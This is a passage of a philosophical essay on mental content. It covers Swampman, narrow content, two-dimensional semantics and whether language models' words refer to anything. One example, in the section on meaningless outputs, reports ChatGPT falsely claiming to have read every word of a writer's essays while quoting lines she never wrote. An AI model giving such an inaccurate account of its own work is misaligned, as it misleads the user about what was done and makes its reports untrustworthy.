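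Lalor held that each of Swampman's thoughts needs its own connection to what it is about, although the connection can be indirect. If Swampman wants to climb a beech, he can ask a passerby where to find one, and the answer connects him to beeches through other people's use of the word. Lalor considered giving Swampman all his Davidson-style content at once, as soon as some contact tied him to Earth, but decided this was too generous, because Swampman could then think about the politician Pat Buchanan without ever having heard of him.

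Lalor says learning need not involve failed attempts, because someone who rides a bicycle perfectly on the first try is really riding it. This is persuasive about the skill. But one encounter with a fly is also an encounter with a small, dark, moving thing, so it cannot show which of these the state is about. It was already hard to separate them by appealing to selection over many generations, and a few seconds of feedback provide much less evidence. It is also hard to see how Swampman's first wave could be a mistake. If he had waved at a floating seed, and the seed had kept him waving, the same reasoning would make his state about the seed.

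### Functions without a past

Other philosophers also link content to success but do not require a history. Papineau admits that their theories seem to explain everything his does, and that these philosophers can still treat past selection as the cause of our mental abilities. They deny only that past selection is part of what it is to have content.

One such theory, success semantics, goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927. On this theory, a belief is true when acting on it would satisfy the person's desires. J. T. Whyte added in 1990 that a desire is satisfied by whatever typically results from it and makes it go away. Swampman's belief that the bank is dry would be true if walking to the bank would get him out of the water, as he wants, so he can have true beliefs immediately. The word "typically" is a problem because none of his desires has resulted in anything yet, so the theory has to be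 about what would result from them.

Bence Nanay builds this idea into the definition of function. On his modal account, an effect can be a trait's function if it would contribute to the organism's fitness, whether or not it ever has. Pumping is therefore the function of Swampman's heart from the moment he forms. The account also implies that the heart of Lalor's double has failed, because pumping would have kept the double alive. If we can say which imagined circumstances matter, then Neander's claim that defects require a history is too strong.

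A modal account of function has to specify which circumstances count, which is difficult because almost any effect would be useful in some circumstances. Sneezing would help an animal whose predators were afraid of loud noises, but that doesn't make scaring predators the function of a sneeze. Shea argues that unless the past determines which circumstances count, there will be far too many functions. A defender of the modal account can limit attention to circumstances close to the organism's actual ones, which would exclude predators that fear noise. But this leaves the functions as vague as the notion of closeness.

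Millikan had raised a similar problem for the proposal that Swampman's dispositions settle what he refers to. He is disposed to recognize Davidson's wife, but not if she wears a disguise designed to fool him. He would call a fruit from another planet an apple if it looked exactly like one. Without glasses he might recognize nothing, and if we allow him glasses, we have to say whether to allow a telescope too. Davidson learned to recognize people and fruit in particular conditions, which gives us at least a starting point for saying when his judgments should be reliable, but Swampman has no such history of learning. This is a strong argument against the claim that Swampman's dispositions give his thoughts exactly the same contents as Davidson's, but a weaker one against the claim that he represents something wet around his feet.

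Shea's second objection to functions based on future benefits is that a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why Swampman is reaching for the branch now, whereas past benefits explain why Davidson reaches for branches. But the objection matters only if content has to explain where a behavior came from. Someone who thinks content has to explain only how the behavior works can accept Nanay's functions.

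Organizational accounts rely on an organism's ability to maintain itself. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard proposed in 2002 that functions are contributions to the persistence of such a system. Swampman's heart pumps blood to the rest of his body, which keeps the heart alive, so the heart has a function almost as soon as it beats. Shea borrowed part of his own account from this idea. The main problem with the idea, as Paul Griffiths pointed out, is that many traits help offspring but harm the individual. Males of several small Australian marsupial species put so much effort into a single mating season that they greatly increase their own risk of death. Their mating behavior surely has a function other than self-preservation.

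A goal-contribution account avoids this by counting reproduction among an organism's goals. Christopher Boorse defended such a view in 1976, ten years before Davidson's address. He asked what we would say if we discovered that lions had once sprung into existence by an enormous leap. In a passage that Lalor quotes, Boorse answers that we would conclude that chance had produced a complicated functional organization, and would not withdraw all our claims about what the parts of lions are for. Swampman's organs would likewise have functions as soon as he appeared. But the account then needs an explanation of what a goal is. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, but the bottom is not its goal. If goals are just what a creature wants, the account can't be used to explain how wanting gets its content.

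### Demski and the message in the gas

Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety, takes up the same choice in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. Demski's theory is that a thing means what it has been optimized to reflect, where "optimized" can have two senses. A thing is historically optimized if some process, such as evolution or a person's effort, improved it. It is structurally optimized if assuming that it serves a purpose predicts its features well. For example, we can predict many of a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming they are good ways to win. Similarly, we can predict a lot about Swampman's brain by assuming his thoughts fit the world, so his thoughts are structurally optimized and have meaning from the start.

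Structural optimization seems to give meaning to other accidents as well as to Swampman's thoughts. Gas molecules pass through enormous numbers of arrangements, and somewhere in the universe some of them may briefly spell "1+1=2". Assuming a purpose predicts the behavior of that patch of gas well at that moment. Demski considers the reply that the assumption predicts the behavior of gas in general very badly, but a theory of meaning has to apply to individual things. Historical optimization excludes both the message and Swampman's thoughts, at least at first. Demski suggests that Swampman's brain might soon begin to improve his thoughts by comparing them with his surroundings, whereas the message would disperse. He regards either kind of optimization as acceptable.

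A reader's comment on the essay proposes a way to distinguish Swampman from the gas without appealing to history. Swampman's brain has parts that produce signals and parts that use them to guide his body, and the gas has neither. This seems a better distinction, since the message in the gas doesn't help explain anything the gas does. But the reader admits that it may not settle what a signal means. A signal in Swampman's brain affects many other parts, and without a past it is unclear which of them the signal is for.

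## What present structure can fix by itself: narrow content from the 1980s to trained networks

Swampman matches Davidson atom for atom, so from his first moment he has everything that present physical structure alone can determine. Philosophers who want to credit him with thoughts can therefore ask what exact duplicates must share. Many of them accept that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ, but they hold that a thought can have two kinds of content. Its wide content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. Its narrow content is whatever content every exact duplicate of the thinker must share.

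One reason to believe in narrow content is that Oscar and his double behave alike. In Fodor's 1987 argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, beliefs cause behavior because of their content, and a thing's causal powers depend only on its internal properties. So beliefs must have a content that depends only on what is inside the believer. An astronaut on the Moon can lift weights that most people couldn't lift on Earth, but she isn't stronger than they are, because we should compare people's strength in the same place. Similarly, Oscar gets H₂O from his tap and his double gets XYZ, but each would get what the other gets if they changed places. Burge replied that we often describe causal powers relative to a normal environment. A heart and an organ for pumping waste may be different kinds of organ even if a surgeon could swap them.

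Saul Kripke's story about Pierre gives another reason for narrow content. Pierre grows up in France, where he hears that "Londres" is pretty and believes it. Later he moves to London, learns English from his neighbors and decides that "London" is not pretty. He never realizes that both names refer to the same city. His beliefs contradict each other in their wide content, but he could not discover this by thinking harder, and he isn't being irrational. Narrow content is supposed to capture how the world seems to Pierre.

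### Fodor's function

In 1987 Fodor proposed that the narrow content of a thought is a function that takes a context and returns a wide content. For the thought that Oscar and his double both express with "Water is wet", the function returns the content that H₂O is wet if the context is Earth, and that XYZ is wet if the context is Twin Earth.

The context has to include the place where the thinker acquired the concept. Otherwise the function would assign the wrong content to Oscar's thoughts on his first morning on Twin Earth, when he is still thinking about H₂O. So on Fodor's proposal, the past still helps to fix wide content. Swampman would share Davidson's function, but he has no past to include in the context.

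Fodor himself saw two difficulties. First, nobody can state a narrow content, because any English sentence we might use has a wide content. Second, a function of this kind is neither true nor false. If Lake Superior were full of XYZ, Oscar's thought "Lake Superior is full of water" would be false and his double's would be true, although both thoughts have the same function.

Ned Block added a third difficulty. To work out the function, we have to imagine the same thought in different contexts, so we need to know what makes it the same thought. If it only needs the same form, like a written word, then in some contexts that form will mean "steel". If it needs the same wide content, the function will return H₂O everywhere. If it needs the same narrow content, we are assuming what we wanted to explain. By 1995 Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content matters to psychology.

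### Conceptual role

Block had outlined a different theory in 1986. He identified a state's conceptual role with the way it interacts with other states in reasoning and decision, between what comes in through the senses and what comes out as behavior. Suppose that a woman's brain uses a symbol, \*, in the following way:

- When she believes P and believes Q, she tends to believe P\*Q.
- When she believes P\*Q, she tends to believe P.
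- When she believes P\*Q, she tends to believe Q.

It seems reasonable to conclude that \* means "and". Her exact duplicate would reason the same way, so the symbol would mean "and" in the duplicate's brain too, even if the duplicate had no past.

The theory is less convincing for a word like "water". If every inference counts towards a concept's role, someone who learns that water expands when it freezes has changed the meaning of "water", and also of "ice", "pipe" and everything else connected with them. People who disagreed about anything would hardly ever share a concept. The theory also has trouble with mistakes in reasoning, because a conceptual role includes the fallacies people are prone to, whereas rules of inference are about how they should reason. And a role connects thoughts to other thoughts without specifying how the world must be for any of them to be true. Block himself thought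 conceptual role helps to determine content, but left open whether it is a kind of content.

### Two-dimensional semantics

Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, tries to describe a narrow content that can be true or false. He starts with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. An intension is a rule that gives a word's extension or a thought's truth value in each possible world. On his account, most words and thoughts have two intensions, because there are two ways to consider a possible world.

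There are two ways to think about a world where XYZ fills the lakes. If it turns out to be our own world, because chemists have made a mistake and the liquid around us has always been XYZ, then water is XYZ. But if the chemists are right, the world is only a way things could have been, and if Putnam and Kripke are also right, XYZ would have looked like water there without being water.

The primary intension of a word gives its extension in each world taken as the actual one. The secondary intension gives its extension in each alternative world, once we have settled what the actual world is like. In this paper Chalmers calls them the epistemic and the subjunctive intension. A world taken as actual also needs a center, which marks a person and a time. If the universe contains both Earth and Twin Earth, I can't tell what my word "water" refers to until I know which planet I am on.

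We can put both intensions in one table, where the entry F(V, W) is what counts as water in world W if V is the actual world.

| World taken as actual (V) | What counts as water in E | What counts as water in T |
|---|---|---|
| E: H₂O fills the lakes | H₂O | H₂O |
| T: XYZ fills the lakes | XYZ | XYZ |

The secondary intension is F(A, W), where A is the actual world. For Oscar this is the top row, and for his double it is the bottom row. The primary intension is F(V, V), the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It picks out H₂O in E and XYZ in T, and both men share it. Roughly, it picks out the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and oceans around the thinker.

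Thoughts made up of such concepts have narrow truth conditions. Suppose that Oscar and his double each think, "There is water in my pool." If they accepted that XYZ fills the lakes around them and also their pools, both should conclude that their thoughts are true. If they accepted that XYZ fills the lakes but H₂O fills their pools, both should conclude that their thoughts are false. The same holds for any duplicate, including a brain in a vat.

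Primary intensions also explain why Pierre is not irrational. His "Londres" picks out a famous city he has heard people call by that name, and his "London" picks out the grimy city he lives in. There is a possible world in which these are different cities and both his beliefs are true. Beliefs about things that don't exist have primary intensions too. A girl may be excited on Christmas Eve because she thinks Santa Claus is coming, and her excitement needs the same kind of explanation as it would if he existed.

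On this account, Davidson's childhood may explain how he acquired the concept of water, but Swampman has a concept with the same primary intension. This is the clearest account so far of what Swampman could think in his first moment.

### Can anyone state it, and is it really narrow?

Chalmers's account faces a milder form of Fodor's difficulty about stating narrow content. The words "liquid" and "lakes" in the phrase "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes" may themselves have wide contents. Chalmers treats the phrase as an approximation of the primary intension, which is the whole pattern of verdicts that the thinker should reach about different worlds. But someone has to describe those worlds to the thinker without using any word whose reference could differ between Earth and Twin Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether a language could contain enough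 words whose reference stays the same. If it couldn't, "water" would have no well-defined primary intension.

Block and Robert Stalnaker criticized a similar proposal, on which the narrow content of a thought is true in a world if that thought, occurring there, would be true. In some worlds, the mental sentence that Oscar uses for "Water is wet" means that dogs have fur, so it would be true there even if nothing were like water. Chalmers avoids this by asking what Oscar should conclude here and now if he accepts that a given world is actual. The thought need not occur in that world, so "Someone is thinking" can be false in a world without thinkers. But this reply requires a thinker who can consider a hypothesis and reason from it, and it is unclear how to apply it to a frog.

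The most sustained attack on narrow content is a 2018 book by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne. In *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they concede that some narrow content is trivially available, because we could assign the same content to every thought and duplicates would then share it. They ask whether any narrow content is useful. To be useful, a thought's content should at least determine, together with the thought's circumstances, whether the thought is true.

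Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices and each thinks, "I am in room 250," but one of them is in room 251. Their thoughts have the same narrow content and occur in the same world, so the circumstances that determine whether a thought is true must include who is thinking. They must also include the time, because someone whose inner life repeats itself could have the same thought twice and be right only once. A world with a center, meaning a particular thinker and time, includes both.

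In a further example, Mirror Man's left half is an exact mirror image of his right half. A living man stands on one side of him and a perfect wax copy on the other. Each half of his brain has the thought "That is human." The two thoughts match in every internal respect and belong to the same person at the same time in the same world, but only one is true. We could still give them the same content if its truth depended on circumstances that included the individual thought. But then we could give all thoughts the same content and explain every difference in truth by the circumstances, which would make narrow content useless.

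Some critics question whether Mirror Man is possible as described. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, asks why Mirror Man is one person rather than two people joined. Jerzak also doubts that we can locate a particular belief in one half of a brain, since we credit people with beliefs largely to explain what the whole person does. And if it matters which side of the body a thought is on, the two thoughts don't match. Content that depended on left and right in this way would not depend on the environment as Putnam thought.

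Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that many of the arguments in Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's *Narrow Content* are irrelevant because they don't separate indexical thoughts (those involving words such as "I" and "here") from others. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, argues that a more traditional framework would strengthen the case against internalism.

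According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers has also suggested that content could depend on which individual thought it belongs to and still be internal. This would handle Mirror Man, but it gives up the claim that duplicates share all their content, which is the claim that would give Swampman Davidson's thoughts. It seems better to say that narrow content belongs to a thinker as a whole. Two thoughts inside one thinker may be hard to tell apart by their narrow content, as Mirror Man shows, but two whole thinkers who match inside could still share something worth calling content.

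### Two models with the same weights

Exact duplicates can be described using language models instead of living bodies and a lightning strike. The following example is invented, and nobody has trained such a pair of models.

1. Up to 1750, writers on Earth and Twin Earth happen to produce the same texts, letter for letter. None of the texts contains the chemical formula of water.
2. Centuries later, engineers on each planet train a text-only model on these texts. They use the same program and the same random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the passages. Their machines also round numbers in the same way.
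3. At each step of training, the program calculates new weights from the current weights and the next passages. If the two models have the same weights before a step, they therefore have the same weights after it.
4. They start with the same weights, so they finish with the same weights.

The lakes of the two planets can affect the weights only through the texts, and the texts are identical. If we give both models the sentence "The lake is full of water", the last word produces the same activations in both. The table assumes that this shared state has content, and that a model's word refers to whatever the writers of its training text used the word for. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The table also includes a third world, N, where random noise produced the same letters and nobody has ever used the word "water".

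| World taken as actual | Picks out in E | Picks out in T | Picks out in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: writers surrounded by H₂O produced the text | H₂O | H₂O | H₂O |
| T: writers surrounded by XYZ produced the text | XYZ | XYZ | XYZ |
| N: noise produced the text | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The two models share their weights, their activations and every disposition to print a particular word next. So they share the conceptual role of "water", if a language model has such roles. They also share the diagonal of the table, which is H₂O in E, XYZ in T and nothing in N. They differ in their rows, so "The lake is full of water" is about H₂O when the Earth model prints it and about XYZ when the other model does.

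This difference is only about which content the state has. Both models went through the same training, on texts by people who drank from lakes and wrote about it. The model in N did too, but no writer connects its words to anything. If its words mean nothing, the reason must be this missing connection, since it has as much training history as the others.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes another pair of identical models and draws the opposite lesson. Suppose a pre-trained model is already so good at conversation that further training with human feedback leaves every weight unchanged. Some philosophers hold that only such feedback enables a model's words to refer. They would have to say that this model's words refer only after the further training. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people then put the earlier and later versions on the internet and copied them,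 some of the identical copies would understand language and others would not.

It does seem absurd that a procedure with no effect on a model could give its words meaning for the first time, but that doesn't rule out every difference between identical files. Two photographs could match in every dot and still be pictures of different people, because one identical twin sat for the first and her sister sat for the second. The Earth model and its double differ in the same way. Their difference comes from the writers' lakes and existed before training began.

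### What could replace perception?

Oscar's primary intension for "water" depends on how water looks and tastes and on where he is. A text-only model has never tasted anything and has no lake nearby. A possible substitute comes from Chalmers's account of people who defer to others. The primary intension of Putnam's word "elm" picks out roughly whatever people around him call an elm. Likewise, the model's state might pick out whatever the writers of its training text called "water". The table above uses this rule.

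But a person defers about some words and relies on her own experience for others. She knows what people are and what it is to call something by a name. If the model defers about every word, its concept of a writer picks out whatever the writers called "writers", and the rule is circular. The model would also lack the neutral words that a thinker needs to consider which world is actual. If we asked both models whether water is XYZ if XYZ fills the lakes, they would print the same answer. This would show what they are disposed to print, but a primary intension depends on what a thinker should conclude.

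One way out of the circle starts from the tokens. Chalmers notes that when someone looks at a thing and thinks, "That is pretty," the word "that" often picks out the cause of a certain experience. The model receives tokens somewhat as Oscar receives experiences, so perhaps its "water" picks out whatever led people to write that token in the patterns where it occurs. The model would then have to represent the text as having a cause as well as patterns.

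The other way out relies on structure alone. We could take everything the model is disposed to print, ignore what each word means, and keep only the pattern of relations among the words. The words would then refer to whatever things in the world have the same pattern of relations. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman found the basic problem with proposals of this kind when he criticized Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world.

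Suppose a model has one state each for Paris, Lyon and Marseille, and the states are ordered like the cities from north to south. A fork, a spoon and a knife can match the states just as well. We pair the fork with the Paris state, the spoon with Lyon's and the knife with Marseille's, then invent a relation that holds from the fork to the spoon, from the spoon to the knife, and from the fork to the knife. This relation puts the cutlery in the same order as the states.

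This works for any number of states. Let R be a relation among n states, take any n objects, and let f pair each state with a different object. We can define a relation R′ that holds between f(a) and f(b) exactly when R holds between a and b. The objects then have the same structure as the states. For ten states and ten objects, there are 3,628,800 ways to choose f. So if we know only that something in the world has a certain structure, we know little more than that the world contains enough things.

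One reply is that thoughts can be about only the more natural relations. Being north of something is a real feature of the world, while the relation among the cutlery is artificial, so this restriction would remove most of the unwanted matches. It doesn't require a history, but it doesn't make content purely internal either, because which relations are natural depends on the world. It also doesn't help with the twin models, since H₂O and XYZ are equally natural and fit the same texts.

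Søgaard replies that we can't freely choose the relations among a language model's states, because a standard measure, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, already fixes how similar two states are. This is true, but in Newman's argument we keep the relations among the states and invent new ones among the objects. Fixing the measure therefore helps when we compare a language model with an image model, but not when we compare it with objects such as forks and spoons. The two models both have fixed measures, so a good match between them is surprising.

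Søgaard also points out that the match between a model and the world is at best a homomorphism, which preserves relations but need not pair things one to one. This seems to worsen the problem, because a less demanding match is easier to find. His better reply is that the relations must be ones that people can interpret, such as distance in time or being a kind of something. But if people's interpretations select the relations, the model's structure doesn't fix the content by itself. Shea would count only matches that help explain how a system performs its task. That would exclude the cutlery, but on his theory most systems get their tasks from design or from their past.

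### Is conceptual role enough?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a language model can grasp meanings without any contact with what words refer to. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, words such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have no clear referents but are still meaningful, because they get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. People use these concepts when they write, so text is good evidence of how the concepts are related, and a model can learn those relations from it.

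The examples show that a word can have meaning without referring to anything, but not that a whole language can. We understand "perpetual motion machine" because we understand "motion" and "machine", which both refer to things that exist. Millière and Buckner also note that Block's conceptual roles ran from the senses to behavior, and a language model has neither in any straightforward way. It is also unclear whether a model that has learned which words tend to come after others has learned which conclusions follow from which premises.

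In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that conceptual role isn't enough to give meaning even to logical words, which should be the easiest case for Piantadosi and Hill because nobody expects "and" to refer to an object. An AND-gate is an electronic component with two inputs and one output, and its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. This pattern matches the rules for "and", but 1 and 0 could stand for bright and dim, or for high and low voltage, instead of true and false. In their view, a model's "and" means *and* only if the strings on either side of it already express something true or false.

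The gate can even fit two logical words at once. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", it computes "and". If we swap the two meanings, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes "or". A defender of conceptual role can answer that speakers, unlike a single gate, assert what they take to be true and act on it, which shows which of their states count as true. This is a good answer for Oscar, but applying it to a text-only model requires showing that printing a sentence can be a way of asserting it.

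Even with that answer, conceptual role could not make "water" refer to H₂O in the Earth model and to XYZ in its double, because the role is the same in both. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they don't think meaning depends mainly on reference. They could say that the two words mean the same thing, just as Oscar and his double share a primary intension. But the writers on the two planets meant different liquids by "water", so on this view each model would have learned only part of what its writers meant.

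## 2020 to 2026: language models as minds confined to text

The twin models' words could refer to different liquids only because people on each planet had drunk from lakes and written about it. Many critics doubt that this is enough, because the models have only ever received text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a language model to a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. In their argument, as Koch explains in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the octopus might learn to use the word "coconut" just as people do, but it would not know what the word means. It has never been on land, so it can't connect the word to coconuts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

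### How a model differs from Putnam's brains

The octopus and a text-only model are in some ways like a brain in a vat, because all three have only signals to go on. But their signals come from different places.

| | Putnam's brain in a vat | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Where its input comes from | Machinery that happens to exist, with nobody behind it | Books, articles and websites, and later users' messages |
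| Speakers who have had contact with ordinary things | None, because everyone has always been in a vat | The people who wrote the text, and the users |
| What its output does | Its commands to move change what the computer sends next | Nothing in pre-training; in use, its words join its own input and people may act on them |
| What its input varies with | The state of the computer's program | What people wrote and, less reliably, what they wrote about |

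Unlike a language model in pre-training, a brain in a vat can learn the effects of its actions, because its view changes when it tries to turn its head. In pre-training, the next token is whatever the writer wrote, regardless of what the model predicted.

The most important difference for Putnam's argument is that his brains have nobody from whom to borrow the word "tree", while a text-only model learns from the writing of millions of people who have seen trees. A philosopher can therefore accept Putnam's causal constraint, deny that his brains refer to trees, and still hold that a model's word "tree" refers to them. Putnam would not have agreed, but his argument that a conversing machine does not refer relied on more than the causal constraint.

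A closer counterpart of Putnam's brain in a vat would be a model trained on text that nobody wrote. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy imagine one trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. Even if it became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, no speaker would connect its word "tree" to trees, so the causal constraint would rule out reference, as it does for the brains.

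### What would senses add?

Text-only models are now a limiting case, since current leading models also take images and use tools such as web search, and related models control robots. If a text-only model's words can refer to trees, reference doesn't require cameras, but if they can't, cameras would seem to be a natural fix.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière test this idea with a thought experiment about a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Millions of people have one from birth. Engineers cut the recordings into short clips, perhaps five seconds each, and train a network to predict the next clip from the ones before it. Given a snippet of someone's life, this "S-model" can continue it indefinitely, with sights, sounds, speech and movements indistinguishable from a real recording. Its states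 for the word "apple" would be richly connected to the look of apples and the movements of picking one up.

But the S-model has never touched an apple either. Like a text-only model, it has learned to predict records of other people's dealings with the world. So Coelho Mollo and Millière separate a word's connections to sensory states from its reference to things, and argue that a model could have either without the other. They think the two models differ only in degree, because the recordings contain much more information about the world than text does.

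Suppose engineers train a second S-model on recordings from Putnam's brains, which have always been in vats, and the computer's simulation is so good that these recordings match the first set exactly. The two S-models would be identical, but only the first one's data would come from encounters with real apples. By the causal constraint, the second could not refer to apples, however rich its input, so adding senses is not enough for reference.

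The thought experiment doesn't show that text is enough, though. The S-model has states that correspond to the sight and sound of people talking, so it might avoid the circularity of a text-only model, which defers to the writers of its text even about what "writer" means.

In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states don't gain new referents merely because the model is attached to a robot that carries out its commands. They are more interested in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language, the robot's posture and its actions together. Some of these systems' inner states survive training because they help the robot act successfully. This makes the robot more like an animal than like the S-model, which only predicts what other bodies did.

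There are four main answers to what a text-only model's words refer to: nothing, tokens, the ordinary things human writers had in mind, or the elements of a structure.

### Nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs are meaningless:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and beliefs.
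3. So the words that language models produce have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support line 1 with ambiguous words. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would call her statement false, because she meant the animal. They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to determine which language a speaker is using. When Sita says, "There is something in the boot," her intentions help to settle whether she is speaking British English, where a boot can be part of a car, or Canadian English, where it goes on a foot. She need not be able to state these intentions. It is enough that she has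 a concept for each meaning and that a thought containing one of those concepts leads her to speak.

Their case for line 2 is weaker. They point out that a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. But this is true only of the initial list, which the model's layers then change according to the surrounding words. Their other point is that the same kind of network can learn from brain scans or amino acid sequences, and that nothing in its calculations marks the numbers as language. A neuron deep in Sita's brain likewise receives only pulses, whether they began in her eyes or her ears. If this doesn't prevent her from having concepts, it is unclear why it should prevent a model from having them.

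They have a better argument based on how a model chooses its words. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and wants to pass this on. She could phrase her answer in many ways, but they would all express the same belief. A model picks each token partly at random, and different runs can produce answers that contradict each other. When they do, this suggests that no single belief lies behind them.

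People learn from chatbots' answers even if those answers are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by what they call ersatz meaning. A reader who finds an English sentence in an ant trail can interpret it as if a competent speaker had written it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and reads that bats can, will assume that "bats" stands for the animals. The reader gains a true belief even if the chatbot's word stood for nothing.

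In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) accept that chatbots probably lack the relevant intentions but reject line 1. In one of their examples, a doctor means to text a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but sends the message to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse tests a patient at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, though the doctor didn't mean to give any. So words can have a public meaning that differs from what the speaker had in mind.

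They add that critics of chatbots rely on this public meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It wrote "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she had never written. To call that sentence false, we have to take it to mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that it was false only on its ersatz meaning. But then a chatbot's errors exist only in its readers' interpretations, and Baggio and Murphy worry that this puts too much of the burden of truth on readers.

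The doctor's text shows that a sentence's meaning need not match its writer's intention, but it doesn't quite show that a sentence can have a meaning with no intention behind it, because the doctor did mean to write English to someone. Sita's bat shows that intentions determine which of a word's two existing meanings applies. Most of a chatbot's words are not ambiguous in context, so the example gives little reason to think that they mean nothing.

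### Tokens and their statistics

Putnam suggested that the word "tree", as used by a brain in a vat, might refer to features of the computer's program. By analogy, "tree" as used by a language model might refer to a token, or to the patterns in which the token occurs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière recount a 1990 example from Stevan Harnad that makes this view attractive. Someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters. The learner could find out a lot about which characters occur together, but it is hard to see how he could find out that one of them stands for horses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model is in much the same position. They argue that because its training consists entirely of predicting tokens, any beliefs it had would be about the correlations between tokens. *On the Semantics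 of Large Language Models* (2025) also denies that text-only models refer to external reality, at least directly, but allows that a model's representation of one expression might refer to another expression.

This answer misidentifies which outputs are mistakes. Suppose a model's training text often credits Peano with Gödel's proof, and the model writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. If the sentence were about which tokens usually go together, it would be correct, but anyone who checked it against the history of logic would call it an error. The argument from training also resembles the claim that Oscar's thoughts must be about patterns of light because only light reaches his eyes. A frog's signal can be about flies even though it depends on light, and whether a model's states are about the world in a similar way depends on what training selects them for.

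The view that a language model represents only tokens is more plausible for its inner states than for the words it prints. A typesetter who knows no Greek might set a page of Greek history while thinking only about the shapes of the letters, but the words on the page would still be about Athens. In the same way, a model's activations could represent only tokens while the word "Paris" in its output referred to the city.

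### Ordinary things, by way of human writers

Mandelkern and Linzen defend this answer. They argue that the strings of symbols a model takes as input have histories of use that connect them to things. In their example, Luke can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence about him, and a model might do so after training on the same sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly compare a model's inner states to people's thoughts about enriched uranium. Most people have never been near it, but they can think about it because a chain of other people's words connects them to it. The model would be one more link in such a chain.

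Ostertag replied in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that a word's history of contact with things is not enough to determine what it refers to. Whenever people on Earth have used "water" for the liquid in front of them, oxygen has been there too, because water contains it. That history explains why "water" doesn't refer to XYZ, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Putnam faced a version of this problem, because his envatted brains are in contact with their own vat.

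The people who wrote the training text had already settled that "water" did not refer to oxygen. A model doesn't have to settle this again if it can inherit the reference from them. Ostertag doubts that it can, because Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the required intention can be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they leave open whether a model can have it. Koch goes further and argues that models inherit the reference of names from their training text even if they have no mental states at all. The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break the chain of reference, but not that the chain also breaks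 when there is no intention.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that a photocopier has no intentions, yet its copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is not sensitive to meaning, because training would have produced the same weights if the writers of its training text had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but completely different meanings. But a photocopier would also have made the same copy of a book in that language, and the copy would have meant what that book meant, so insensitivity to meaning does not prevent inheriting it. Their stronger objection is that a copier preserves a whole text, while a model writes new ones. A defender must argue that words keep their reference when a model puts them into new sentences, as they do when people write new sentences.

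Søgaard thinks this answer is too generous. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same connection to human writers as a good one. In another example, two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door." One learns to predict "door" from "slams", and the other from "Benny". Their histories are the same, but the first seems to have understood more. This is a serious objection to the claim that history alone gives a model understanding or inner states with content. It is a weaker objection to the same claim about printed words, because even a bad photocopier produces words that refer.

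The answer also fits some words better than others. Baggio and Murphy accept a version of it for names and for words such as "water", but they ask what "here" refers to when a model prints it, since the model has no obvious location. "We" is difficult for the same reason, since it depends on who is speaking and whom the speaker means to include. They also doubt that the history of a word like "democracy" leads back to any object, and suggest it leads to concepts in people's minds.

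### Elements of a structure

Chalmers holds that when people who have always lived in a matrix say "tree", they refer to something in the computer. His essay was about simulated worlds, but someone might extend it to language models, so that a model's "tree" would refer to whatever has the right place in the structure behind the text.

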